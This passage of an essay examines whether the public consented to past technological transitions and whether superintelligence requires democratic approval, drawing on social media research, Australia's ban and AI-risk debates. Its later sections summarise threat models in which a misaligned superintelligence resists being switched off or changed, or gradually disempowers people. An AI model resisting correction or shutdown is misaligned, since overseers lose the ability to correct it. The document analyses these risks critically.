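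Public services can go further and require internet use by default. Since 2014 Denmark has required residents aged 15 and over to receive official letters electronically unless they obtain an exemption. Its national postal company stopped delivering letters at the end of 2025, leaving the remaining post to a private firm. Many employers accept applications only online. People can still refuse a particular app, but those who refuse the internet altogether may go without a job or struggle to claim a benefit.

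### What students would pay for everyone to leave

In a collective trap, people use a product because others do, though many would prefer that nobody had it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) tests whether TikTok and Instagram are such traps.

Suppose a student's well-being would be 0 if Instagram did not exist. Once everyone she knows uses it, her well-being is −10 if she joins and −30 if she stays out, so she joins. An economist who saw only that choice would conclude that Instagram benefits her by 20 units, even though she would be 10 units better off if it did not exist.

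The researchers write a person's well-being as u(x, X), where x is 1 if she uses the product and 0 if she does not, and X is the share of other people who use it. The usual measure of a free product's benefit, u(1, X) − u(0, X), compares using it with being left out. Their measure, u(1, X) − u(0, 0), compares using it with a world where nobody does. She is in a trap if the first measure is positive and the second is negative.

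To estimate both, they ran an online experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked how much money each student would want for deactivating her account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. They would later draw an offer at random. A student who had asked for $50 would receive $60 and deactivate her account if the offer was $60, but would keep her account if the offer was $40. This gave students a reason to answer honestly, since a student willing to accept $50 who asked for $80 could miss a $60 offer.

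They then asked what she would want if they were also asking all the other participants at her university to deactivate. Finally, they asked how much she would pay, or need to be paid, to have all the participants, including her, deactivate together. They promised to carry out this group deactivation if they could recruit two thirds of the students at a university. The average answers are in *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026).

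| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users want to be paid, if they leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Users want to be paid, if others are also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Users would pay, if everyone leaves | $24 | $6 |
| Users and non-users together would pay, if everyone leaves | $43 | $9 |

About 90% of users wanted money to quit on their own, but 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay to have the platform removed from campus. Among users who wished their platform did not exist, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave the fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. Only 5% of students wanted a world without map apps, which nobody feels left out for not having, so the result for social media probably does not come from a general dislike of phones or technology companies.

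These figures are strong evidence against treating use as consent. Many of these students used a product every day that they would have paid to remove, and observers who saw only their behaviour would have counted them as satisfied customers. The people who lived quietly under Hume's usurper could be misread in the same way. This doubt also applies to the claim that people consent to AI by using chatbots.

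But the experiment doesn't show that the students would have refused social media if someone had asked them first. They were pricing four weeks without it, and a month's break may appeal to people who wouldn't want to abolish it. When the researchers asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, though 60% would pay for a break from it. For Instagram the share was 57%, a majority, but switching it off would still overrule more than four in ten users.

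The sample was also narrow. Older people may worry less about missing out, and many of the students' friends were not at their university. In the 2023 working paper on the experiment (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues), only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in a deactivation. Some declined because they feared missing out, so the volunteers may have been less attached to the platforms than other students. The Instagram sample included only 25 non-users. The students also had some reason to doubt that a whole campus would ever deactivate, and put the chance at about 45% for Instagram. Even so, nearly all of these students could have left at any time, and many wanted others to leave with them.

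### Australia tries to decide afterwards

A law can make people leave a social media platform together. In November 2024 Australia's parliament required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million for companies that fail. A parliamentary committee gave the public one day to comment on the bill, though a YouGov poll that month found 77% support. The children the bill would restrict were too young to vote. The law took effect on 10 December 2025.

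The first results were weak. Australia's internet regulator, eSafety, found that more than eight in ten teenagers were still using social media three months later, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). Most children aged 10 to 15 used it as often as before, and their parents knew less about what they were doing. The share of children with an account fell, though, from 52% to 42%, according to Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026). Use can stay high while accounts disappear because people can watch many videos without logging in. There was also no clear sign that children turned to AI chatbots instead. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports no statistically significant change in children's use of chatbots.

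Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) summarises a smaller study that university researchers published in December 2026. Of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15, 57 had lost an account since the law took effect, but 105 had kept or created at least one. They spent about as much time on social media each day as a similar group surveyed in February 2024. Only 60 said any platform had asked them to verify their age.

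Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says it removed more than 1.5 million accounts in the first year, according to The Irish Times' *One year on from Australia’s social media ban* (2026). We can't tell from this figure how many children left, since one child can have several accounts and open new ones. The government defended the law by comparing it to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). The comparison is fair up to a point, since few people think a drinking age is useless just because some teenagers drink, but leaving social media can cut a teenager off from her friends in a way that turning down a beer doesn't.

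The experiment with American students suggests why a badly enforced ban could make things worse for those who obey it. The students wanted about $50 to leave while others stayed, but would pay for everyone to leave. A 14-year-old who loses her account while about three quarters of her classmates keep theirs is in much the same position as a student who leaves while others stay. The ban would have to remove most of her classmates before she gained much from their absence. Australia's results are therefore better evidence about weak age checks than about what would happen if teenagers left together.

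Other governments acted before these results were available. Denmark announced plans for an age limit of 15 in November 2025, Malaysia announced a limit of 16 the same month, and the lower house of the French parliament voted for a limit of 15 in January 2026. Nine American states had also passed laws on minors' use of social media by late 2025, though some only require a parent's permission.

### What can still be changed

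The public can still change many parts of the internet without losing the rest. Congress amended Section 230 in 2018 to allow more lawsuits over sex trafficking. By early 2026, 34 American states had banned or restricted phones in schools. Teachers can enforce these rules far more easily than websites can check children's ages, and a school that regrets its ban can drop it within a week.

Governments could also regulate the features that put non-users at a disadvantage. TikTok, for example, doesn't show comments to people without an account, and X doesn't show them full threads. Bursztyn and colleagues prefer rules about such features to a ban for adults, since many people enjoy these platforms. Friends or students can also agree to take a break together. Some of the researchers have a commercial interest in this idea, because they founded a company, Nomo, to organise such breaks. Nobody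 knows yet whether many people will want them.

Giving up the internet as a whole would be much harder. In early 2011, Egypt's government cut off nearly all access for five days to hinder protests. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated that the shutdown cost Egypt at least $90 million, and Egypt depended on the internet far less then than most countries do now. A country that wanted to do without it today would first have to reopen bank branches, print forms again and hire people to process them. Countries that want children off social media still expect parents to bank, work and pay taxes online.

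## 2023 to 2026, when the historical record became an argument about AI

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and about 100 million people were using it two months later. Like the internet's users, they joined individually, and nobody asked the public whether it wanted the far more powerful systems OpenAI hoped to build. By spring 2023, writers on both sides of the debate over slowing AI down were citing printing, coal and nuclear power as evidence.

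### Cowen, Alexander and what nobody foresaw

*Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a Marginal Revolution post by the economist Tyler Cowen, uses history to argue for going ahead with AI. He wrote that nobody at the start of printing or the fossil-fuel era had much idea of the changes to come. Printing made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Hitler and Mao. Even so, he thinks anyone replaying history "would take the printing press in a heartbeat".

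Because such predictions fail, Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, treating every specific scenario, including human extinction, as unlikely. He adds that destruction is easier to describe than a coherent future, so people who discuss the subject for long enough talk themselves into pessimism.

Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that having no idea what will happen is no reason to expect it to be fine. He gave the example of astronomers seeing a hundred-mile-long starship approaching Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, but few people would relax. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want, such as uranium or converts, would not reduce the chance that they kill everyone to 1%, because the items are not equally likely and anyone can make the list longer. Alexander put the chance that AI causes human extinction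 at 33%.

Cowen's case might rest instead on humanity's track record. Alexander imagines someone counting a hundred major inventions since farming, none of which killed everybody. He counters that a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, and the predecessor has always died out. Neither count is much use, because most inventions had no way of killing everyone, and earlier human species such as *Homo habilis* did not design their successors.

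The count of harmless inventions is also less reassuring than it seems. If something has not happened in n trials, a rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance of it happening in the next one at 1 ÷ (n + 2), which is about 1% after a hundred inventions. By Pearl Buck's account, Arthur Compton would have stopped work on the atomic bomb over a risk of about three in a million.

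The historical record also can't include human extinction, because only survivors can examine it. Suppose humanity had made ten inventions that each had a 10% chance of killing everyone. It would have had about a 35% chance of surviving all ten (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and the survivors would have seen the same record of survival as if all ten had been harmless. This bias applies only to extinction, since lesser disasters leave people to record them.

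Cowen's history is about half right. People mostly missed the largest effects of new technologies but often saw the immediate ones. Nobody in 1700 expected coal to warm the planet, but Nottinghamshire's knitters saw what wide frames would do to their trade, Jevons described Britain's dependence on coal in 1865, and Franck's committee predicted an arms race before the first atomic bomb fell. Cowen is also less agnostic than he recommends, because he expects "immense benefits" from AI. If nobody can foresee the harms, it is hard to see how he can foresee the benefits.

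Cowen has a better argument, which Alexander mostly passes over. He writes that the long calm most living Americans have known is ending anyway, so keeping things as they are isn't an option. If America holds back, it may get the upheaval without the benefits, and China may build the technology instead. He sees no prospect of international cooperation.

This is a serious reason to doubt that one country gains by pausing alone. But a country can hold back one technology and still advance in others, as Switzerland has done with genetically modified crops. Uncertainty about the risks doesn't excuse anyone from asking for the public's consent either, since people can knowingly agree to a risk that nobody fully understands, as volunteers in early drug trials do.

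### Hanson on voters who see too clearly

In April 2023 another economist, Robin Hanson, argued on his blog Overcoming Bias that the danger comes when people do see the future. In four decades of talking to audiences about the future, he had found them vaguely optimistic until somebody described a distant one in plausible detail, which made them deeply uncomfortable. He concluded that if people in the past had understood what changes were coming, most would probably have voted against most of them.

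Hanson offers two examples. Fifty years earlier, the public pictured a nuclear-powered future unusually vividly and "basically voted no", and more recently it did much the same with the genetic engineering of humans. If change has been good on the whole, progress has depended partly on public ignorance of what was coming. Chatbots could reduce that ignorance by making a future full of AI easy to believe in. The world might vote to stop this change, then the next big one, "until progress grinds to a halt".

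The actual votes only partly support Hanson. Austria still rejects nuclear power, but Sweden is now planning new reactors, and the Cambridge residents who studied recombinant DNA research approved it, though they were judging a nearby laboratory rather than the remote future he has in mind.

People who objected to past technologies also tended to want less than Hanson's argument implies. For example, the knitters' bill of 1812 would not have stopped industrialization.

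Hanson is right that refusing a technology can do great harm, as Germany's closure of its reactors probably did, and those who demand consent often leave this out. A permanent refusal also does far more harm than a delay. British real wages rose by 123% between 1840 and 1900, or about 1.35% a year. If the same rise had begun ten years later, a worker in 1900 would have earned about an eighth less, and without it he would have earned less than half as much.

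Hanson's argument is awkward for anyone defending how past transitions happened, because if informed people would have refused them, they lacked even hypothetical consent. Some fierce critics of AI share his belief about voters. In Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (2026), Émile Torres predicts that the public would probably vote to end the effort to build superintelligence, citing a survey in which only 10% of Americans were more excited than concerned about AI. Torres calls building it without permission "a form of tyranny". Hanson and Torres expect roughly the same vote but disagree about whether anyone should have to respect it.

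### Whether the survivors' approval counts

Hanson expects human values to drift a long way even without AI, and suggests that people today should be glad the ancient Greeks did not force their values on the future. His case depends on the claim that change has been good on the whole, but the people judging that claim were shaped by the changes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines a version of this problem in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*.

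Carlsmith replies that nearly everyone is glad of whatever process gave them their values. If people today accidentally created a future full of beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, those beings would be glad that nobody had intervened, but their approval would not reassure us. He argues that a better test is whether the Greeks would have been glad of the change in values on reflection. Perhaps someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery is wrong, in which case he would have come to endorse abolition. Hanson cannot easily use this defence, because he doubts that reasoning had much to do with how values changed.

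The same test is harder for industrialization to pass than a poll of living Britons would be. It requires asking a fully informed knitter in 1812 whether his great-grandchildren's wages were worth his own ruin. His great-grandchildren can't answer for him, though he might say yes, since people do make sacrifices for their descendants.

Carlsmith's doubt doesn't undermine every kind of approval. A forager and a modern parent have very different values, but both would rather their children lived. Later generations' approval is decent evidence that a technology did good if it brought something people already wanted, but weaker evidence if the technology also shaped what people wanted.

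### A green light as well as guardrails

Other writers drew the opposite lesson from the absence of public decisions. In *AGI and Democracy*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, ask whether democracies should allow anyone to pursue artificial general intelligence at all. They mean a system that can perform any cognitive task at least as well as a typical human, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. The essay is dated March 2023 but was evidently written in early 2024.

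Lazar and Pascal point out that public debate had been about guardrails, meaning rules to limit the harm AI does while companies build it. They want a "democratic greenlight" before anyone builds AGI. In a democracy the people are supposed to govern together, but a few people at a few companies were deciding whether to create a technology that might reshape the public's lives more than any earlier invention. Lazar and Pascal deny that AGI is inevitable, and cite human cloning as a technology that societies chose to hold back.

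Human cloning is a real precedent for restraint but a rather easy one, because hardly anyone wanted a cloned baby and no company stood to earn billions from the procedure. Resisting cloning does not show that a society can resist a technology its businesses and armies badly want.

More usefully, the essay distinguishes democratic input from democratic control. A company that invites the public's views still decides which questions to ask and what to do with the answers. With tens of billions of dollars invested, Lazar and Pascal expect investors' interests to prevail when they conflict with the public's. The journalist Garrison Lovely gives an example in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026). The AI company Anthropic and a nonprofit invited about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, but did not ask them whether Claude should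 exist.

Lazar and Pascal also worry about what would happen if an AI governed better than people do. Clubs, then agencies, then whole countries would be tempted to let it make their rules, and eventually to let it choose their aims. Without anyone seizing power, citizens could lose the habit of self-government through a series of steps that each seemed sensible, much as households lost their high street by driving to the supermarket.

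### Three objections to asking the public

The journalist Sigal Samuel, writing for Vox in 2024, challenged three common reasons for not asking the public. One is that people consent to AI by using it. Samuel answers that consent ought to be informed, and that people often take up a technology because they fear falling behind at work. The experiment in which students would have paid to have TikTok removed from campus supports her. It also seems plainly right, as she adds, that someone who happily uses a chatbot to check a letter has not agreed to anyone building a machine that outthinks everyone.

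Another objection is that the public knows too little. Henry Ford supposedly said that if he had asked people what they wanted, they would have asked for faster horses (there is little evidence that he did). Samuel accepts that a few individuals launched many great inventions without asking the public. She suggests that consulting many people would have been hard before mass communication, and that those inventions did not threaten to wipe out humanity. She wants the public to set the direction of policy and leave the technical details to others.

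Her excuse for earlier generations applies fully to farming but hardly at all to industrialization. Parliament had received the workers' petitions, and Congress could have held a proper debate before it opened the internet's backbone to business.

Samuel also argues that governments did seek oversight of the few technologies dangerous enough to threaten everyone, citing the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons. These are better precedents for control than for prior consent. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force 25 years after Hiroshima, and diplomats negotiated it without any public vote. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which Samuel mentions elsewhere, is a closer precedent for prior consent, because governments agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit before anyone had stationed them there.

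She uses that treaty to answer the last objection, that nobody can stop innovation. Her other examples are the 1970s moratorium on some DNA experiments, human cloning, and heritable changes to human genes. But in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. A court sent him to prison, and no clinic has openly followed him. Restraint can fail once and still hold in general, which is good enough for gene editing but might not be for a technology that could do irreparable harm the first time restraint fails.

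### "No one. Honestly, no one"

In November 2025 the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). He said he was uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI, which was one reason he had always supported regulation.

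Altman had raised the question himself in a 2016 interview, as Torres recalls. He said OpenAI was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a governance board, because outsiders would otherwise wonder why the people at OpenAI got to decide what happened to them. OpenAI never created such a board.

Amodei also told Cooper that AI "is an experiment" and that Anthropic was trying to put guardrails on it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. The word was unfortunate, since medical researchers must get people's agreement before experimenting on them.

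By September 2026 Anthropic's CEO was calling it "very strange" that a private company was building this technology, and saying that the government and the public needed a stake in it (Rupar, 2026). The same month he told another interviewer that several elected governments might one day govern AI jointly, which would be "the work of years". On 25 November he rejected a report that some Anthropic staff wanted to hand some decisions to superintelligent systems. He insisted that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

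Lovely answered within hours. "No one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance", he wrote, arguing that any legitimate process would begin with whether to build the technology. He also noted that Amodei thinks AI equal to a "country of geniuses" could arrive as soon as 2027, while the joint governance Amodei describes would take years. By the time that governance existed, the public might have a say only in how to live with the result.

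Lovely asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who built the first nuclear weapon and was merely open to letting governments have a say. This is a good argument against private control. But the US government built the first nuclear weapon without telling voters or most of Congress, so government control of AI would not by itself give the public a choice.

### Mud huts

The exchange with Cooper was circulating again that month. *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (Bolt, 2026) ran on the conservative site Townhall under a headline promising to explain why it was "OK" that no one had elected Amodei. One retort in the renewed argument was that if people had voted on technology, everyone would still be living in mud huts.

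The retort is Hanson's argument without his qualifications. As a claim about history it is a guess, because no Neolithic village voted, and the modern publics that did vote accepted some technologies and refused others.

Another flaw in the argument is the inference that because nobody asked the public, nobody needs to. For most of medicine's history, doctors decided on treatment without explaining the alternatives, and an American court first used the phrase "informed consent" only in 1957. Few people conclude from this that patients had no right to an explanation before then. Medicine kept improving after doctors had to ask, though the paperwork does slow some research.

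Societies have long adopted new technologies without asking the public, which is evidence that asking is difficult. It was impossible for farming, and anyone who demands it for AI should be able to say how it would work. In Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires*, the columnist Steven Boykey Sidley calls for a public vote on AI but admits that he has no idea what question should be on the ballot. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, by the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026), instead proposes a citizens' assembly with members drawn from the whole world.

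Sidley also quotes the technology critic Tristan Harris, who says the heads of the leading laboratories privately expect an 80% chance of utopia and a 20% chance that everyone dies, and are willing to take that bet. "Did they ask us?" Harris asks. The figures are his summary of other people's views, but they clearly show the problem with judging a gamble by its result.

Suppose the laboratories' AI really does have a 20% chance of killing everyone, and everyone survives. Nearly everyone will be glad, and many will say the critics were foolish to object. But survivors would say this however reckless the bet was, and if it had failed, everyone would be dead. A man who secretly bets his neighbour's savings on roulette has done something wrong even if he doubles the money and the neighbour keeps it. With eight billion people alive, a 20% chance of killing everyone amounts to 1.6 billion expected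 deaths.

Most of the earlier transitions were not gambles of this sort. The knitters were almost certain to lose and the mill owners to profit, so the issue was who bore the losses rather than chance. The Trinity test is the closest match, but the physicists had calculated that it would not ignite the atmosphere.

### When a majority should not decide

In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, the writer Andy Masley raises a different objection to the demand for public approval. He imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim and votes on everything anyone wants to build. The Muslims buy land for a mosque, but most of their neighbours think it will promote a false religion and will probably vote it down.

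Masley objects to what he calls homogenizing democracy, in which the majority's idea of a good life becomes everybody's. He prefers pluralist democracy, which gives people control over their government but stops them from using it to run one another's lives. If a quarter of people like a product, half hate it and the rest don't care, he thinks it obvious that hating it doesn't give the majority the right to ban it. About a quarter of Americans use chatbots every day, and he thinks protesters who claim that "no one is asking for these" are trying to avoid counting those users as part of the public.

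He has a point against Torres, who writes as though the whole public dislikes AI. A vote to abolish chatbots would overrule tens of millions of people who find them useful.

The mosque is a favourable example, though, because it has very little effect on people who don't attend. Technologies often affect non-users more, and people who lose their bank branch because others went online may reasonably want a say. Masley accepts that harm to others matters but thinks critics exaggerate the harm from data centres, which in his view impose no more on their neighbours than other industries do.

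He makes an exception for extreme dangers. He argues that people are entitled to decide whether their neighbours may own nuclear weapons, and likewise to demand protection from AI that might threaten human survival, make terrible weapons easy to obtain, or concentrate power in a few companies. He admits he doesn't know what form that protection should take.

Superintelligence could do all of these things, according to its developers. Masley's defence of chatbots therefore does not justify developing it against the public's wishes. But how well the exception works depends on who decides when it applies, because people who simply dislike AI have a motive to call every new model a catastrophe, and companies have a motive to treat each one as just a product.

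## Whether superintelligence differs from the earlier transitions in kind or in degree

The retort about mud huts depends on superintelligence being comparable to earlier technologies such as the plough. Masley's exception for extreme dangers rests on the assumption that it may not be. Novelty alone can't settle the disagreement, because every technology is new in some respect. For example, superintelligence would run on computer chips, unlike the plough, but that difference doesn't give anyone a stronger claim to be consulted.

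A feature of superintelligence should count as a difference in kind only if none of the five earlier transitions had it and it changes what the people making the transition owe to those it affects. The table compares the five with superintelligence. Nobody has built superintelligence, so its row records what people expect or fear.

| Transition | Speed | Who decided | Foresight | Chance to refuse | Worst outcome | What later people could correct |
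|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | Thousands of years | Nobody in particular | Almost none | Some communities, while numbers were low | Poorer health, and foragers driven off their land | Very little, once populations had grown |
| Industrialization | About a century in Britain | Thousands of owners, helped by Parliament | Workers saw the immediate effects | Petitions, which Parliament overruled | Millions dead in the Soviet famine | Hours, safety and taxes, but not factories |
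| Fossil fuels | Over two centuries | Millions of users, and governments | Clear by 1990, after dependence had set in | Little, for any one person | Climate damage lasting centuries | Future emissions, but hardly any past warming |
| Nuclear weapons | Six years | A few officials and scientists | Good, among insiders | None for the public; Britain had a veto | A war that kills a large share of humanity | The number of warheads, but not the knowledge |
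| Internet | About thirty years | Officials and companies, then billions of users | Partial | Individual, at a growing cost | Exclusion from work and services | Many of the rules, but not the whole network |
| Superintelligence | Disputed, from weeks to decades | A few companies and governments | Builders warn of extinction, but can't say how it would happen | Still open | Human extinction | Perhaps nothing |

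Most entries in the last row, for superintelligence, have a near match in an earlier row. For example, a few people decided to build the atomic bomb, it took them six years, and a nuclear war could kill billions. Only the final entry has no obvious match, because the earlier transitions took away particular options but always left people in charge who could change something.

### Decades of adoption

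The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for continuity in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are normal, and expect it to change a great deal, but over decades. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations rearrange their work around them. They argue that each stage can only happen so fast, so a sudden improvement in AI models doesn't cause an equally sudden change in society.

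Their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, gives air traffic control as an example of how slow the last stage can be. It still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay.

If they are right, the public will have many chances to shape AI after companies have built it, much as British voters shaped factory work. Asking for the public's consent beforehand would still be courteous, but it would matter less.

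The AI Futures Project, which forecasts rapid AI progress, disputes six claims from *AI as Normal Technology* in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They include the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it safely even if its aims differ from theirs.

Nuclear weapons are also an awkward case for Narayanan and Kapoor's theory, which holds that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. These weapons changed the world without spreading through homes and offices, and fallout from the Trinity test landed on ranches while the bomb was still in development. A sufficiently dangerous AI system might also cause harm without having any customers.

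Narayanan (2026) later qualified his theory in *What will be left for us to work on?*, calling it correct "unless and until" there is some break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. In a note that September, he wrote that people stay in control partly because they are still a bottleneck in the work, and that full self-improvement is where "this balance of agency can break". He considers full self-improvement a better target for regulation than superintelligence itself.

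He still doubts that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because many of the obstacles lie outside the technology. But he and his critics largely agree on what event would make the history of electricity a poor guide.

### Hanson's doubling times

Robin Hanson, who expects voters to block most big changes if they see them coming, also places AI in a historical series, but a much faster one. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he estimated how long the world economy took to double under foraging and under farming. The table uses those estimates and his later figure of about 15 years for industry to show what would follow if the next speed-up resembled one of the last two.

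| Way of life | Time for the economy to double | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 61 times |
| The next one | 22 to 90 days | 61 to 246 times |

If the doubling time is now 15 years, or about 5,480 days, dividing by 246 gives a next doubling time of 22 days, and dividing by 61 gives 90. The 2000 paper gave industry a doubling time of 6.3 years, faster than the world economy has ever doubled. With that figure, the next doubling time would be 9 to 16 days.

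Two speed-ups are very little to extrapolate from, and Hanson thought the pattern only weakly suggestive. The early figures also rest largely on guesses about population. The radiocarbon study, which found that forager and early farming populations grew at the same rate, is hard to reconcile with a 246-fold jump in growth rate.

If the slowest of these figures is right, the economy would double every 90 days and grow about 16-fold in a year, roughly as much as the world economy has grown since 1950. Britain passed its first effective Factory Act some seventy years after industrialization began. Even if a parliament responded within two years, the economy would by then be about 270 times larger than the one its law was designed for.

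A large enough difference in degree can matter as much as a difference in kind. Speed is a matter of degree, but a transition this fast would change what people are owed. Those who bring about a slow change can leave later generations to correct the mistakes. If the change will be over before anyone can pass a law, the public must have a say beforehand or it will have none.

### A technology that could resist correction

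Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the bluntest case for a difference in kind in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Engineers adjust billions of numbers in an AI system until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its aims line by line, and this can leave it with aims nobody intended. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the process to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, only for people to invent sweeteners that supply almost none.

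A superintelligence with unintended aims would have reason to stop people from switching it off or changing it, and might be clever enough to succeed. Its makers could test their safety methods only on weaker systems, but would have to get everything right on the first try with one that could kill them. Yudkowsky and Soares liken this to launching a space probe, which engineers can't reach once it has left.

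A technology that could plan its own defence would be new. Nuclear weapons could not do this, and governments have scrapped most of their warheads since the 1980s. People did defend the weapons, as mill owners defended their machines and oil companies their markets, but people can lose elections, change their minds and die.

Losing the ability to correct mistakes would also change what decision-makers owe the public. When later people can correct a mistake, those who made it can at least say that the decision is open to review. If nobody can correct it, public approval could make a difference only if it were given beforehand.

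The argument depends on two disputed claims: that training will produce dangerous aims, and that a system could become capable enough to act on them even if everyone resisted. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, thinks people worry too much about whether the machine obeys. In his view, the power a superintelligence confers matters most, since even a perfectly obedient one could do enormous damage for a dictator or a doomsday cult. That danger is real, but it looks more like the danger from nuclear weapons, because a human being would still be giving the orders and other people could try to stop them.

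### When nobody needs the public

People might also lose the power to correct course even if no machine rebels. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies and governments mostly serve people because they depend on them. Wages have made up around 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictatorship has to keep enough of its people fed and willing to work.

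If AI does most jobs better and more cheaply, firms that keep human staff will lose business to those that don't. Workers then lose their wages, influence as consumers and ability to threaten a strike. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to care what citizens want. Companies can use their new wealth to influence politics and culture, which makes the process harder to resist. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could become "effectively irreversible" without any sudden jump in what AI can do.

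During industrialization, British workers won shorter hours, legal unions and eventually the vote in a country that couldn't run its mills without them. Carvalho (2025) writes in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that machines took over physical tasks and workers moved into jobs that demanded more thought. If machines can do those jobs too, there may be "no more rungs left on the cognitive ladder".

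Nuclear weapons are a partial precedent for superintelligence. Elaine Scarry complained that they let a few leaders wage war without needing soldiers who might refuse. But those leaders still depended on everyone else for food, taxes and work, including building the bombs. Superintelligence could make people unnecessary for nearly everything, which no earlier technology threatened to do.

There are reasons for doubt. Some governments already live mainly on oil revenue and listen less to their citizens, so part of the danger is familiar. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Citizens would also keep the vote for much of the process, and could use it to tax AI companies or reserve some decisions for people while governments still had to listen. Kulveit and colleagues explain why this would be difficult,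 but they do not claim that it would fail.

Some peoples have already lost all control over their future in earlier transitions. Carvalho thinks the closest precedent for the worst case of superintelligence is what colonialism did to indigenous societies. The last foragers in Denmark also could do nothing about the farmers who replaced them.

A technological transition that wronged everyone would be new. Eighty years after the Trinity nuclear test, Congress compensated families who had lived nearby, because there was still a human government to admit the wrong. If superintelligence wronged humanity as a whole, nobody could do the same.

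*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) identifies a related difference in political theory. Citizens can hold rulers to account only if they can follow the rulers' reasons and recognise an abuse. Theorists take this ability for granted because rulers and ruled have always had roughly similar minds. Rost tests an imagined superintelligence with limited powers of government against six requirements, including accountability and the ability to correct it, and finds that it fails four.

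Better institutions might repair two of these failures. It would be harder to repair the other two, which are that citizens couldn't understand the reasons for decisions and would always be at the mercy of something far more capable, even if it treated them well. Robert Dahl could object that nuclear experts were no wiser than other people about what risks to run. A superintelligence might be wiser, so his objection would have to rest on people's right to govern themselves. Rost's argument applies only if people give a superintelligence authority or it seizes authority, so a system that only answered questions would raise fewer of these problems.

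### Builders who state the odds

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2025 Elon Musk, whose company also builds advanced AI, put the chance of annihilation at 20%. Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, which could include disasters short of extinction. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, the median estimate for extinction or something similarly bad was 5%.

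The Los Alamos physicists could show by calculation why a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Nobody can do a similar calculation for superintelligence, so estimates of its risk are personal judgements. Nielsen points out that Szilard and Einstein could tell Roosevelt which materials would split and how an explosion would follow. People who warn about superintelligence can't be so specific, because any plan they could describe in detail would not need superhuman intelligence to invent.

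Others doubt the warnings altogether. James O’Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that executives talk about extinction because it makes them seem indispensable and draws attention away from harm their companies are already doing. Several Anthropic employees had written that the AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. Newport (2026) replied, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and that the companies are many innovations away from it.

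Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 458* that only "hubris or insanity" could lead someone to think the technology carries no risk. The companies have an interest in sounding important, but this is hard to read as salesmanship alone. The public has grounds to demand an explanation either way, because Clark and the others are knowingly exposing everyone else to the danger if they mean what they say, and misleading the public about a technology it may have to live with if they are exaggerating.

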